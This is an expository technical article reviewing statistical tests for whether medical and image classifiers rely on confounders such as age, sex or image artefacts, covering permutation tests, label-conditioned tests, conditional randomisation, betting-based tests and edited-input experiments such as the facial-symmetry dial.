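In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses. They used data from a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease, in which motion sensors recorded participants walking for 30 seconds. Participants with Parkinson's were usually older than those without, and age affects how people walk, so a classifier could do well by recognising older people.

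In a restricted permutation, the analyst shuffles the diagnoses only among people in the same group, retrains the classifier on the shuffled diagnoses and measures its performance. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used six groups, based on sex and three age ranges. The shuffling breaks the direct link between a person's walking and their diagnosis, but diagnoses remain more common in the older groups, so a classifier can still beat chance by recognising a person's group.

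The classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses had an AUC of about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. With the real diagnoses, the AUC was above 0.81, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues estimated that it would be only about 0.66 without confounding. When they selected patients and controls of matching sex and age range, the AUC for shuffled diagnoses fell to about 0.5. Weighting participants to balance the groups reduced the confounding but did not remove it.

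A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that this method can give a misleading estimate of the confounding. Suppose that Parkinson's changes a measurement of walking and age does not. Let age and diagnosis have a correlation of 0.6, and let the measurement have a correlation of 0.5 with the diagnosis. With all variables rescaled to variance 1, the average covariance between the measurement and the shuffled diagnosis is

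$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{walking}, \text{age}) \times \mathrm{Cov}(\text{diagnosis}, \text{age}) = (0.5 \times 0.6) \times 0.6 = 0.18.$$

Age doesn't affect the measurement, so its contribution should be zero. But the measurement reveals the disease, which is more common in older people. The measurement therefore still helps predict someone's age group, and through it their shuffled diagnosis. So the AUC of 0.7 doesn't show how much the original classifiers relied on age and sex.

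Chaibub Neto and colleagues switched to a set of independence tests that includes the label-conditioned test. They applied these tests to random forests, which combine many decision trees, trained on data from 3,944 participants. If a correction removes age from the walking measurements, the score should be independent of age given the diagnosis. Matching patients and controls by age removes only the connection between age and diagnosis. Age still affects walking, so the score can still vary with age within each diagnosis, and a positive label-conditioned test does not mean that matching has failed.

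The tests exposed a problem with feature regression. Chaibub Neto and colleagues fitted a straight line in age to each measurement and subtracted the line's prediction, but the scores still depended on age within each diagnosis, and the AUC even rose. The measurement with the strongest remaining link to age had originally taken only two values. Suppose these are 0 and 1, and the line predicts 0.3 at age 40 and 0.5 at age 60. The corrected value is then −0.3 or 0.7 at age 40, and −0.5 or 0.5 at age 60. It is uncorrelated with age, but it reveals a person's age almost perfectly. A random forest can use such a pattern. Spisak's models were linear, which may be why feature regression worked better for them.

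### Equalised odds and sicker patients

When the property is a group, such as sex or ethnicity, the condition X ⊥ P | Y is also a fairness criterion. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) identifies it as equalised odds. For yes-or-no decisions, it means the classifier detects the same share of sick people, and wrongly flags the same share of healthy people, in every group. Demographic parity instead requires the classifier to flag the same share of people in every group, regardless of how many in each group are sick.

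A classifier can violate equalised odds without using the group. Suppose it uses only a valid marker of a disease. In both groups, the marker exceeds the classifier's threshold in 60% of mild cases, 95% of severe cases and 10% of healthy people. Each group has 100 sick and 100 healthy people, but most cases are mild in group A and severe in group B.

| People flagged by the classifier | Group A | Group B |
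|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Severe cases | 19 of 20 | 76 of 80 |
| All sick people | 67 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Healthy people | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The classifier detects 67% of sick people in group A and 88% in group B. Even with only 100 sick people per group, this difference is significant at the 0.001 level, so a label-conditioned test would indicate dependence on the group. Yet changing a patient's group while keeping the marker fixed would never change the decision. Conditioning on the label "sick" does not hold the severity of the disease fixed. Among mild cases alone, the classifier detects 60% in both groups.

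A classifier can also satisfy equalised odds while relying on the group. Suppose someone modifies the decisions for group B by cancelling 24.2% of the positive results at random and flagging 2.7% of the people with negative results. The classifier now detects 67% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups. The decisions satisfy equalised odds, but they now depend on the group, and group B is worse off than before.

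A positive result therefore shows that scores differ between people with the same recorded label. To conclude that the classifier relies on the group, the analyst must also rule out group differences in severity, subtype or anything else that the label leaves out and the classifier might use. If the data includes severity, the analyst can hold it fixed along with the label. If not, the result is still worth reporting, because the classifier misses more sick people in group A. Better detection of mild cases would help those people, but removing information about the group would not.

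The same problem affects the autism model, since people with more pronounced autism may also move more in the scanner. It could also explain some of the dependence on age and skin colour in skin lesion classifiers.

### Retraining with more or less of an attribute

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed what the networks learned, not only observing their scores. In their method, shortcut testing, a network has shared layers and two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for an attribute such as age. A scaling factor controls how the attribute output affects the training of the shared layers. Positive values make these layers encode age more strongly, and negative values make them discard information about it.

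Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They used five random starts for each of 25 scaling factors. To measure how strongly each network encoded age, they froze the shared layers and trained a simple predictor of age on their output. They then estimated how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with patients' age. They conclude that the training produces a shortcut if the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair by this measure.

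Brown and colleagues compared three versions of the training data. In the original version, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without, and stronger encoding of age was correlated with less fairness (rank correlation 0.22). When they selected images so that the age gap grew to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was no longer significant.

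A network can encode an attribute without relying on it. Among networks from which age could be predicted to within about nine years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the data with the large age gap.

In another test, networks that detected acne were much less accurate for older patients, but the size of this gap did not depend significantly on how strongly the networks encoded age (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause. However, the correlation between the gap and age encoding was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the two cases may differ less than the conclusions suggest.

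Shortcut testing has an advantage over the label-conditioned test because it involves an intervention. But the intervention changes the training, so the result describes a family of networks rather than one finished classifier. It can also change more than the encoding of the attribute. In the example with groups A and B, the disease marker is a clue to the group because severe cases are more common in group B. Training a network to discard information about the group could make it discard some information about severity too. The gap between the groups would then shrink, even though the original classifier never used the group. Brown and colleagues partly guard against this by excluding networks with an AUC below 0.8. They also acknowledge that severity may correlate with sensitive attributes and that their method does not yet account for this.

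In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) used the label in a similar way to examine a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They tested whether a network can detect a given attribute in the images. As a check, they invented an attribute that had no effect on the images but was more common among malignant skin lesions. Networks seemed to detect it, with accuracy well above chance, because they could recognise malignant lesions. With the diagnosis held fixed, their predictions contained no information about the invented attribute. Among the real attributes examined in HAM10000, the skin image collection from the 2021 lesion study, the source of the image was the greatest concern because it was easier to detect and more informative about the diagnosis than skin type, rulers or ink marks.

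### Turning the test into a training penalty

Most versions of adversarial debiasing penalise any dependence between an unwanted property and a network's score or the output of one of its inner layers. Conditional adversarial debiasing, which Reimers and colleagues proposed in 2021, penalises only dependence that remains when the label is fixed.

They designed it for a particular kind of bias. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw a scale beside a lesion that they suspect is malignant. The lesion's appearance determines the label. In the training data, it also affects whether there is a scale, but it doesn't when the classifier is in use.

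The debiasing theorem in Reimers's thesis applies to this setting. It shows that a penalty on all dependence would penalize the best classifier, while a penalty on conditional dependence would not.

Reimers and colleagues first tested the method on tiny images of crosses and squares. In the 600 training images, every cross was green and every square was violet, but in the test images colour and shape were independent. One task was to recognise the shape and the other the colour. The table shows the average accuracy over 100 training runs.

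| Training method | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Four earlier methods | 73.6–77.1% | 75.0–83.7% |
| Three conditional penalties | 84.0–85.4% | 86.7–87.1% |

The improvement seems to come from holding the label fixed. The conditional penalty with HSIC as the measure of dependence gave accuracies of 84.6% and 86.8%, compared with 74.4% and 59.0% without conditioning.

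The conditional penalty can work here because the exact shade varies slightly from image to image. If a network uses colour to recognise crosses, its score will vary with the shade of green, and the penalty will discourage this. However, Reimers and colleagues chose the training settings using unbiased validation images, which someone with only biased data would not have.

They also trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using training sets in which fur colour was related to species to varying degrees. In the eight sets where the relation was partial, accuracy with the conditional penalty was 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with the unconditional one, and between 1.0 point lower and 1.8 points higher than with no penalty. When all dogs had light fur and all cats had dark fur, the conditional penalty did not help (61.5%, against 62.7% without a penalty). Fur colour was recorded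 only as light or dark, so it did not vary within either species, and the penalty had no variation to act on.

The theorem assumes that the signal determines the label exactly, so it doesn't allow for differences in severity. In the example with groups A and B, the conditional penalty would be high for the classifier that reads only the disease marker, because its scores for sick people differ between the groups. Training could reduce the penalty by making the classifier less sensitive to the marker, even though the marker is valid.

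### Comparing sensitivity across hospitals

In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) compare how sensitive a trained model is to each input at different sites, such as hospitals. They choose one site as a reference. At every other site, they replace each person's value for one input with a random value from the reference site and record the average change in the prediction. The normalised sensitivity ratio is the variance of these averages across sites, divided by the square of their mean. A ratio of zero means the model is equally sensitive to the input everywhere, and they treat a higher ratio as a sign that the input is a shortcut. The method requires at least three sites.

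In a linear model, the average change is the input's weight multiplied by the average distance between the original and replacement values. The weight cancels out of the ratio, so as long as it is not zero, the ratio reflects only how the input's distribution differs between sites, not how much the model relies on the input. If some hospitals treat sicker patients, a valid disease marker will have a different distribution there, and the method may wrongly classify it as a shortcut. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They tested the method on artificial data and on data about bicycle rentals and wine quality, although hospitals were a main motivation for it.

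## Testing a region or concept given the rest of the input

When the label leaves out something like the severity of a disease, the analyst can also test a part of the input given the rest, by comparing inputs that differ only in that part. Real data rarely contains two such inputs, so the analyst has to generate one of them.

### Drawing replacements

In 2018, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proposed a general way to do this, the conditional randomisation test. The analyst first estimates how the part under test is distributed given the other parts. For a single number this might be a regression with added noise, and for a patch of an image it might be a network that fills holes in pictures. The analyst then draws K replacements for that part, leaves everything else unchanged, and computes the same statistic for the original and for each replacement. The statistic could be the classifier's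 score for one image or its average error on a test set. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of replacements at least as extreme as the original}}{1 + K}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the original value behaves like one more draw, so its result is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 results. The 1 in the numerator counts the original, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(K + 1). Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 replacements, and with 99 replacements the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

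### Is the property informative about the outcome?

Candès and colleagues wanted to find which measurements carry information about an outcome, such as which genes are related to a cancer's response to a drug. Their null hypothesis is that a measurement adds no information about the true outcome Y once all the other measurements are known. In its original form, their test is slow because it refits the model each time it replaces the measurement's values.

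Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, avoid the refitting. They train a model once, compute its error on held-out data, and then recompute the error with replacement values for one measurement. If the measurement is informative and the model uses it, the replacements should make the predictions worse. The p-value is calculated from the number of replacements that give an error no higher than the original.

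The earlier example with two noisy copies of the label shows how this differs from asking what a model uses. The classifier there reads only x₁ and is correct about 94% of the time. If we replace x₁ with values drawn from its distribution given x₂, accuracy falls to about 87%, so with enough data the test flags x₁. Replacing x₂ changes nothing because the classifier doesn't use x₂, so the p-value is 1. The test therefore doesn't detect that x₂ is informative, even though averaging the two numbers would give a better classifier.

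The test can also fail to select a measurement that the model relies on. Tansey and colleagues tested a linear model that predicts how cancer cells respond to the drug PLX4720. The gene RNU6-104P had the fourth-largest coefficient, so the model relied on it. Its p-value was 0.997, which suggests that random replacements almost always predicted the response at least as well as the real values. The test selected only five of the ten measurements with the largest coefficients. Tansey and colleagues point out that a poor model may use an uninformative measurement, and that a correct account of the model should then include that measurement.

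Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, measure the same kind of information with one replacement per input. For input i, they subtract the model's loss on the original from its loss on the replacement:

$$\Delta_i = L(\text{replacement}_i) - L(\text{original}_i).$$

The average of these differences is the conditional predictive impact. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether it is greater than zero. The method also gives a confidence interval for how much the measurement improves the predictions.

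In *Conditional independence testing*, Inácio, Izbicki and Stern (2019) compared retraining a model with reusing it. They shuffled one column of a dataset of diamonds and measured how well a neural network predicted the prices. For the depth column, the p-value was 0.00 when they reused the original network and 0.60 when they retrained the network on each shuffled dataset. Depth in this dataset is a ratio of the stone's other measurements, so a retrained network can do without it even though the original network used it. In their simulations, reusing the model gave valid p-values for whether the outcome depends on a measurement given the others only when the measurements were independent of one another.

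### Replacing patches and words

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, test the model itself. They note that simply substituting the model's score for the outcome would make the null hypothesis almost useless. A neural network usually gives every pixel at least a small influence, so its score depends on each part of the input given the rest. They therefore test whether a region's original content gives an unusually high score compared with uninformative replacements.

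A negative result does not mean that the network ignores the value tested. In one simulation by Burns and colleagues, a network learned to add up the absolute values of 25 numbers, so it used all of them. Each number came from a distribution centred on 4 with probability 0.3, and otherwise usually from one centred on 0. Replacement values came only from the distribution centred on 0. Burns and colleagues count a number as important only if it came from the distribution centred on 4, so the test should not flag any other number, even though the network uses it.

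This test works only if the replacements differ from real data. If a generator perfectly reproduced the true distribution of a region given its surroundings, the original would be just another draw from that distribution. Across many images, the p-value would then fall below 0.05 only about 5% of the time, even if the classifier used only that region. A generator that tends to fill a hole with background avoids this problem because it removes the object.

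Many replacements for every region would be expensive. To test 222 regions at an overall level of 0.05 by dividing the level equally, an analyst would need at least 4,439 replacements for each, or almost a million generated images. Burns and colleagues also propose a faster test with a single replacement per region. It records how much the score drops when the replacement goes in. If the region doesn't matter, a drop is as likely as a rise of the same size, so the number of large rises indicates how many of the large drops are due to chance. The test chooses the smallest cutoff c for which

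$$\frac{1 + \text{number of rises of at least } c}{\text{number of drops of at least } c} \le \alpha.$$

It selects every region whose score drops by at least c. On average, at most a share α of the selected regions should be false discoveries. But this guarantee requires the score changes to be independent, which is unlikely for regions of the same photograph.

Burns and colleagues ran this test at α = 0.2 on Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, using 50 photographs. The test selected 72 of 222 regions they had chosen by hand and 50 of 169 that an object detector had proposed. In a photograph of two impalas, LIME, a popular explanation method, marked only the left one, while the test selected only the right one. Replacing the right impala sharply lowered the probability of the correct class, while replacing the left one hardly changed it. This result is direct evidence about the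 model, but only for the background that the generator produced.

The test was also applied to a network that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. A second network suggested a plausible replacement for each word. At α = 0.15, the test selected about 4% of 95,518 words from 1,000 reviews, often words such as "terrible" and "pleased". Testing single words can miss phrases whose meaning depends on several words together.

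### Testing by betting

A test can also gather evidence one input at a time. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) treats the claim that a quantity follows a probability distribution as an offer to sell any payoff at its expected value under that distribution. A critic who buys a payoff and multiplies the money they staked has evidence against the claim.

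In a test of this kind, the bettor starts with a stake of 1. Before each new observation, the bettor chooses a fraction v of the stake to risk. The payoff κ lies between −1 and 1, and the stake changes from W to

$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,(1 + v\kappa).$$

To test dependence, κ compares the real observation with a version that contains a replacement, and is positive if the real one shows more of the dependence seen in earlier data. If the null hypothesis is true, κ averages zero, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A stake that starts at 1 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because a larger chance would give a bettor who stopped at 20 an average of more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. Reaching 20 therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. A bettor who risks half the stake each round and always receives the full payoff reaches 20 in eight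 rounds, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

The analyst can check the stake after every observation and stop once it reaches 20. An ordinary test would give too many false alarms if the analyst checked it that often and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05.

### Concepts in digits and animals

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) uses bets to test whether a classifier's score depends on a concept such as "stripes". It works with CLIP and similar models, which turn images and words into lists of numbers. The similarity between an image's list and a concept's list measures how much of the concept the image contains. One of the tests holds the amounts of the other concepts fixed and draws a new amount of the concept being tested. A kernel statistic determines the payoff of the bets.

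This test holds only the listed concepts fixed, usually about twenty, not the rest of the image. In Teneggi and Sulam's example, a "dog" score depends on "stick" but might stop depending on it once "tail" and "paws" are fixed. If the list left out "paws", "stick" could still appear to matter.

Teneggi and Sulam checked their method on images of coloured digits in which the number of blue zeros affected the number of green fives, and the green fives and orange threes together affected the number of red threes. A network learned to count each kind of digit with over 99% accuracy. According to the tests, its count of red threes depended on blue zeros, green fives and orange threes, but no longer depended on blue zeros when the other counts were fixed. This matches how they generated the images. With a linear kernel, the tests almost never detected any dependence when the other counts were fixed.

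The result does not show that the network uses green fives to count red threes, because the true number of red threes varies with the number of green fives. A network that used only the red threes would give the same result. Teneggi and Sulam also tested individual images by generating new ones with the same number of green fives, but the number of red threes changed in those images too. Grad-CAM heatmaps marked only the red threes, which may accurately reflect what the network uses, although Teneggi and Sulam consider this potentially misleading. Holding the true number of red threes fixed would help show whether the network uses the green fives, as long as the test used the network's unrounded output, which can still vary when every count is correct.

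In a test with real photographs, they examined how eight models recognise ten kinds of animal. For each animal, they tested ten concepts that apply to it and ten that do not, and ranked all twenty by how quickly the stake grew. The top ten included about 6.5 concepts that apply to the animal when the test held nothing fixed, and about 5.7 when it held the other concepts fixed. Choosing ten at random would give five on average. The second figure is close to chance, but this need not mean the test failed, because the annotations describe the animals rather than what the models use, and fixing closely related concepts can hide a concept that a model uses.

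Testing many concepts also requires a higher threshold. With twenty concepts and a false discovery rate of 0.05, a concept flagged alone must reach a stake of 400. If five concepts are flagged, each must reach 80. Ranking concepts by how quickly their tests reject is convenient, but Teneggi and Sulam have no theoretical guarantee for how long rejection takes.

### Two properties that are exact copies

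Suppose a hospital prints the same mark in the left and right corners of every X-ray. The marks' brightness varies between images, but the two are always equally bright within an image. A classifier's score rises with the brightness of the left mark and doesn't depend on the right mark. If someone edited the brightness of one mark alone, the score would change only if it were the left one. The classifier therefore relies on the left mark and not the right, even though the two never differ in brightness in the data.

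Testing the left mark given the rest of the input holds the right mark fixed. The right mark determines the left mark's brightness, so every replacement is identical to the original. With 99 replacements, all 99 are at least as extreme as the original, so the p-value is (1 + 99)/(1 + 99) = 1. Testing the right mark also gives a p-value of 1.

The label-conditioned test compares X-rays with the same diagnosis. The score varies with the brightness of the left mark, so with enough data the test flags that mark. The right mark has exactly the same values as the left, so it gets the same result. The table shows the result each test would give for three classifiers, assuming that the marks are independent of everything else in the image within each class.

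| Marks the classifier uses | Rest-conditioned test flags | Label-conditioned test flags |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | Neither | Both |
| Left and right | Neither | Both |
| Neither | Neither | Neither |

Replacing both marks together would show that the classifier uses at least one of them, but not which.

If the copies are slightly different, the rest-conditioned test can give the right answer for each mark, but it needs much more data. Let the left mark's brightness have variance 1 within a class, and let the right mark differ from it by independent noise of variance 0.01. The score is the left mark's brightness plus variation of variance 1 from other sources that the test does not hold fixed. Within the class, the score has a correlation of about 0.71 with the left mark and 0.70 with the right. With the right mark also fixed, the correlation with the left mark is only

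$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0099}{0.0099 + 1}} \approx 0.10.$$

A simple correlation test at the 0.05 level needs about 800 images for an 80% chance of detecting this, compared with about 13 when the right mark can vary freely. With the left mark fixed, the correlation between the right mark and the score is exactly zero.

A real classifier can behave similarly when two parts of an image provide the same evidence. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise blood smears that contain at least one infected cell. They divided each image into quarters and tested each quarter eight times, once for every choice of which other quarters to hold fixed. In an image with one infected cell, all eight tests of its quarter were significant. In an image with infected cells in two quarters, the only significant tests for one of those quarters were the four that did not hold the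 other infected quarter fixed. When that other quarter is held fixed, the image still contains an infected cell and the score stays high. A test that held everything else fixed would therefore miss both infected quarters, although the network responds to infected cells. The cells are not copies, and an image with only one of them shows the network's response clearly.

### When the replacements are unrealistic

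Burns and colleagues show that a bad replacement can make a test select an empty patch of sky as well as part of the airship in a photograph. Replacing the part of the airship with plausible sky lowered the classifier's probability for the correct class from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing the empty patch lowered it from 0.970 to 0.811, because the generator had filled the patch with something unrealistic.

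A classifier that ignored the patch of sky would have given the same score whatever the generator drew there. The drop therefore shows that the classifier can respond to that part of the image, but not that the original sky supported its decision. Burns and colleagues recommend looking at the replacements, which makes such cases easy to spot. They also suggest using a second model to filter out unrealistic replacements.

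Small changes in the region can also affect which regions are selected. When Burns and colleagues shifted the detector's boxes by one pixel in each direction, the sets of selected boxes had an average overlap of 0.749 (the number selected both times divided by the number selected at least once). If two sets with that overlap are the same size, about one in seven boxes in each is missing from the other.

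Ignoring the relations between measurements can be much worse. Tansey and colleagues simulated 500 measurements, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and let 40 of them affect the outcome. When they shuffled each measurement without regard to the others, nearly 80% of the measurements they flagged had no effect on the outcome, against a target of 10%. Drawing replacements from an estimated distribution worked much better but still missed the target. Fitting the distribution to 100 resampled datasets and weighting the replacements cautiously brought the rate close to 10%.

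The concept tests are also sensitive to errors in the replacements, because they keep the original score and replace only the recorded amount of the concept. If the replacements have slightly the wrong distribution, the bettor can make money by telling them from real values, even when the score has nothing to do with the concept. More data makes this worse, as it does with the regression errors in other kernel tests. If the replacements are too high by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, the bias is about 0.7 standard errors of the difference in means with 100 inputs, but about 7 with 10,000.

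He and Sutherland designed their 2026 kernel test to reduce this problem. It draws no replacements. Like the earlier kernel tests, it uses two regressions, and it bets that their errors will vary together. The test scales each payoff by the size of the dependence in earlier data, so a weak dependence can still make the stake grow, and then subtracts a safety margin to limit false alarms.

They compared it with three older betting tests. On simple artificial data, all four kept false alarms under control when given the exact distribution they needed. They differed when they had to learn that distribution as the data arrived. One experiment used pictures of simple shapes to test whether the whole picture adds information about the shape once a cropped view is known. It adds none if the crop already contains the whole object. In that case, the older tests soon raised false alarms almost every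 time, while the new one did so much less often.

In another experiment, He and Sutherland tested whether car insurance prices in four US states vary with the share of minority residents in a neighbourhood, given the drivers' risk factors. To measure false alarms, they shuffled prices among drivers with similar risks. Two of the three older tests had false alarm rates near 100%. The third had fewer false alarms but often missed real dependence. The new test kept false alarms low and detected real dependence at least about as well as the others.

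Its false alarm rate is still not guaranteed to stay at 5%. The upper limit that He and Sutherland prove grows with prediction errors and the number of rounds. Analysts should therefore set a maximum number of inputs in advance instead of letting the test run until it rejects.

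## Editing the input to check an observed dependence

Suppose again that, within a class, an object's position X in a photograph and its area A each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Let the classifier's score be

$$P = A - 0.2X + e,$$

where e is independent noise. Across the photographs, the score rises by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average for each unit of X, because objects with a higher X tend to be larger. But moving an object by one unit without resizing it lowers the score by 0.2. With enough data, a label-conditioned test would correctly find that the score depends on position. Anyone who took the trend as a forecast of what moving an object would do would get even the direction wrong.

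The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal questions. Association is about how the score varies with X in the existing data, which in this example is +0.3 per unit. Intervention is about how the score changes on average if someone sets X to a chosen value, written do(X = x), which here is −0.2 per unit. Counterfactual questions are about how a case that has already occurred would have been different. For example, a photograph that scored 1.1 would have scored 0.9 if its object had been one unit further along, because its area and noise would have stayed the same.

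For a classifier, the last two levels differ little, because anyone can run the same program on an edited copy of the same photograph. Making the edit is difficult because someone has to decide what the photograph would have looked like with a different X.

In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) cite a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that answering a question at one level requires data from at least that level. The theorem applies to data without further assumptions. The label-conditioned test adds a causal diagram, whose assumptions can justify concluding that the classifier relies on a property, but not how much the score would change or in which direction. Researchers who use the test accept this limit. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) describe the explanations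 in their earlier cauliflower study as "strictly associational".

### Faces with a dial for symmetry

Unilateral facial palsy is nerve damage that keeps one half of the face from moving normally. Programs that recognise emotions from faces do worse on people with this condition, and Büchner and colleagues suspected the loss of symmetry was one reason. They examined 17 trained classifiers, starting with 288 images of 36 healthy people and 503 images of 36 patients, all trying to look happy. The six classifiers trained on FER2013, a public collection of faces, recognised 97% of the healthy people's smiles but 58% of the patients'.

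For each classifier, Büchner and colleagues tested whether the "happy" score depended on two properties, the presence of palsy and a measure of how similar the two halves of the face looked. They took a majority vote of three tests, cHSIC, CMIknn and FCIT, at a significance level of 0.01. Of the 34 votes, 33 indicated dependence. The exception was the presence of palsy for the version of the DAN classifier trained on the RAF-DB collection.

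Büchner and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not isolate the effect of symmetry. They recorded the patients and the healthy people with different cameras, and 28 of the 36 patients were women, compared with 19 of the healthy group. The label also records only that a person was asked to smile, not how much the face moved.

To change symmetry alone, the researchers rendered artificial faces with FLAME, a three-dimensional face model with separate settings for identity, expression and pose. They added a parameter, s, that scales the movement of the left half of the face. At s = 1 both halves move fully, and at s = 0 the left half stays neutral. A second parameter, t, sets the strength of the expression, from neutral at 0 to full at 1. Camera, lighting, pose and skin texture stay the same for each person.

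Büchner and colleagues created 200 artificial people. For each combination of person, classifier and emotion, a search program found the expression that gave the highest score at full symmetry. They then rendered the face at ten settings of s and 90 settings of t. The settings of t represent a three-second change of expression.

The impact score is the average slope of the classifier's score F along the symmetry dial. If both dials are uniformly distributed, it equals

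$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(s,t)}{\partial s}\,ds\,dt = \int_0^1 \bigl[F(1,t) - F(0,t)\bigr]\,dt.$$

A positive impact score means that the classifier gives higher scores to more symmetric faces. As the second form shows, the impact score depends only on the classifier's scores at the two ends of the symmetry range, so it would be zero for a classifier whose score rose and then fell by the same amount. In practice, Büchner and colleagues estimate the slopes from differences between neighbouring images.

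All 102 impact scores, for 17 classifiers and six emotions, were positive. The highest was 0.0373, for surprise in PosterV2, a classifier trained on RAF-DB. Each step of the dial raised PosterV2's score for surprise by 3.7 percentage points on average. The dial has ten settings, so the nine steps from a frozen half to full symmetry raised the score by about 34 points, averaged over the whole change of expression.

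### The significance test for the impact score

Büchner and colleagues test an impact score by shuffling the classifier's scores among the ten symmetry settings while holding t fixed, then recomputing it. They repeat this 10,000 times to get a two-sided p-value. Each pairing of classifier and emotion is tested on 200 artificial people, so they also apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction, under which the smallest of the 200 p-values must be below 0.05/200 = 0.00025 to count as significant.

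For most classifiers and emotions, the result was significant for all or nearly all of the 200 people, and the lowest count listed is 129. But very small effects were significant too. The impact score for fear in DDAMFN++, a classifier trained on RAF-DB, was only 0.0002, yet it was significant for all 200 people.

The test rejects the null hypothesis easily because neighbouring stages of an expression look almost alike. If a classifier responds slightly differently at one symmetry setting, the difference recurs at many stages, and shuffling each stage separately counts each recurrence as independent evidence. The published counts imply that the test shuffled stages separately. If it had moved each symmetry setting as a block, a steady trend would have had a p-value of about 0.02, since 2 in 90 shuffles put the highest and lowest blocks at the two ends, and could not have passed the correction.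 The size of the impact score is therefore more informative than its significance.

### Do rendered faces stand in for real ones?

The classifiers were trained on photographs and may respond differently to rendered faces. Büchner and colleagues reply that they compare rendered faces only with one another and fitted each expression to the classifier under test. They add that the developers of many of these classifiers advertise them for use on unfamiliar kinds of images.

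This reply supports the conclusion for rendered faces, but not necessarily for photographs. The table shows the percentage of happy faces that four of the classifiers recognised.

| Classifier and training data | Rendered, s = 0 | Rendered, s = 0.5 | Rendered, s = 1 | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResidualMaskingNet, FER2013 | 33.5 | 89.0 | 100 | 92.4 | 59.1 |
| DAN, RAF-DB | 30.0 | 65.5 | 94.5 | 32.3 | 54.3 |
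| PosterV2, RAF-DB | 25.5 | 80.0 | 100 | 8.7 | 38.2 |
| HSEmotion, AffectNet (7 classes) | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

For the first classifier, the results on rendered and real faces agree well. HSEmotion recognised every symmetric rendered smile but none of the real ones, so its behaviour on rendered faces is a poor guide to its behaviour on these photographs. DAN and PosterV2 gave patients higher "happy" scores than healthy people in the photographs, but gave rendered faces lower scores when half the face was frozen. The different cameras could have reversed the trend in the photographs, as area did in the example with X and A, or these classifiers may respond to asymmetry differently in real faces.

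A separate problem is that the dial changes more than symmetry. At s = 0, half of the face shows no expression, so the face as a whole moves only half as much. Consider a classifier that ignores symmetry and simply adds up the movement in both halves:

$$F(s,t) = \frac{t\,(1+s)}{2}.$$

Its slope along s is t/2, which averages ¼ over the change of expression, or about 0.028 for each of the nine steps. Only 12 of the 102 published impact scores are higher. The starting faces also favour a positive result, because the search chose the symmetric expression with the highest score. Most changes to that face would therefore lower the score, whether or not they affected symmetry.

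The existing images allow a better comparison. A symmetric face halfway to the full expression (s = 1, t = ½) moves about as much in total as a fully expressive face with one half frozen (s = 0, t = 1). If classifiers scored the second face lower, that would be better evidence that symmetry itself matters.

The distinction matters less for the practical question of how classifiers treat patients, because palsy reduces movement and symmetry together. But the patients in the study had a form of palsy that also causes involuntary movements, which the renderings leave out.

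### Editing photographs by degrees

Penzel and Denzler apply the same idea to ordinary photographs. They give an image-editing program an instruction such as "change the fur color to black" and produce a series of increasingly strong edits. The program is a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step it predicts the noise once with the instruction c and once without it, then combines the two predictions:

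$$\bar e = e(\varnothing) + g\,\bigl[e(c) - e(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

A larger g makes the image follow the instruction more closely. In one experiment, raising g from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15 gives 92 versions of a photograph.

They summarise the classifier's response with the expected property gradient magnitude, the average absolute slope of its score along the series:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\nabla_X| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|\nabla_X F(x_k)\bigr|.$$

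A value of 0.01 means the score changes by an average of one percentage point per step. Taking absolute values keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. For example, an age classifier's score for "old" might rise as a young person's brown hair turns grey, then fall once it is white, because some young people bleach their hair. The impact score for symmetry would miss this pattern.

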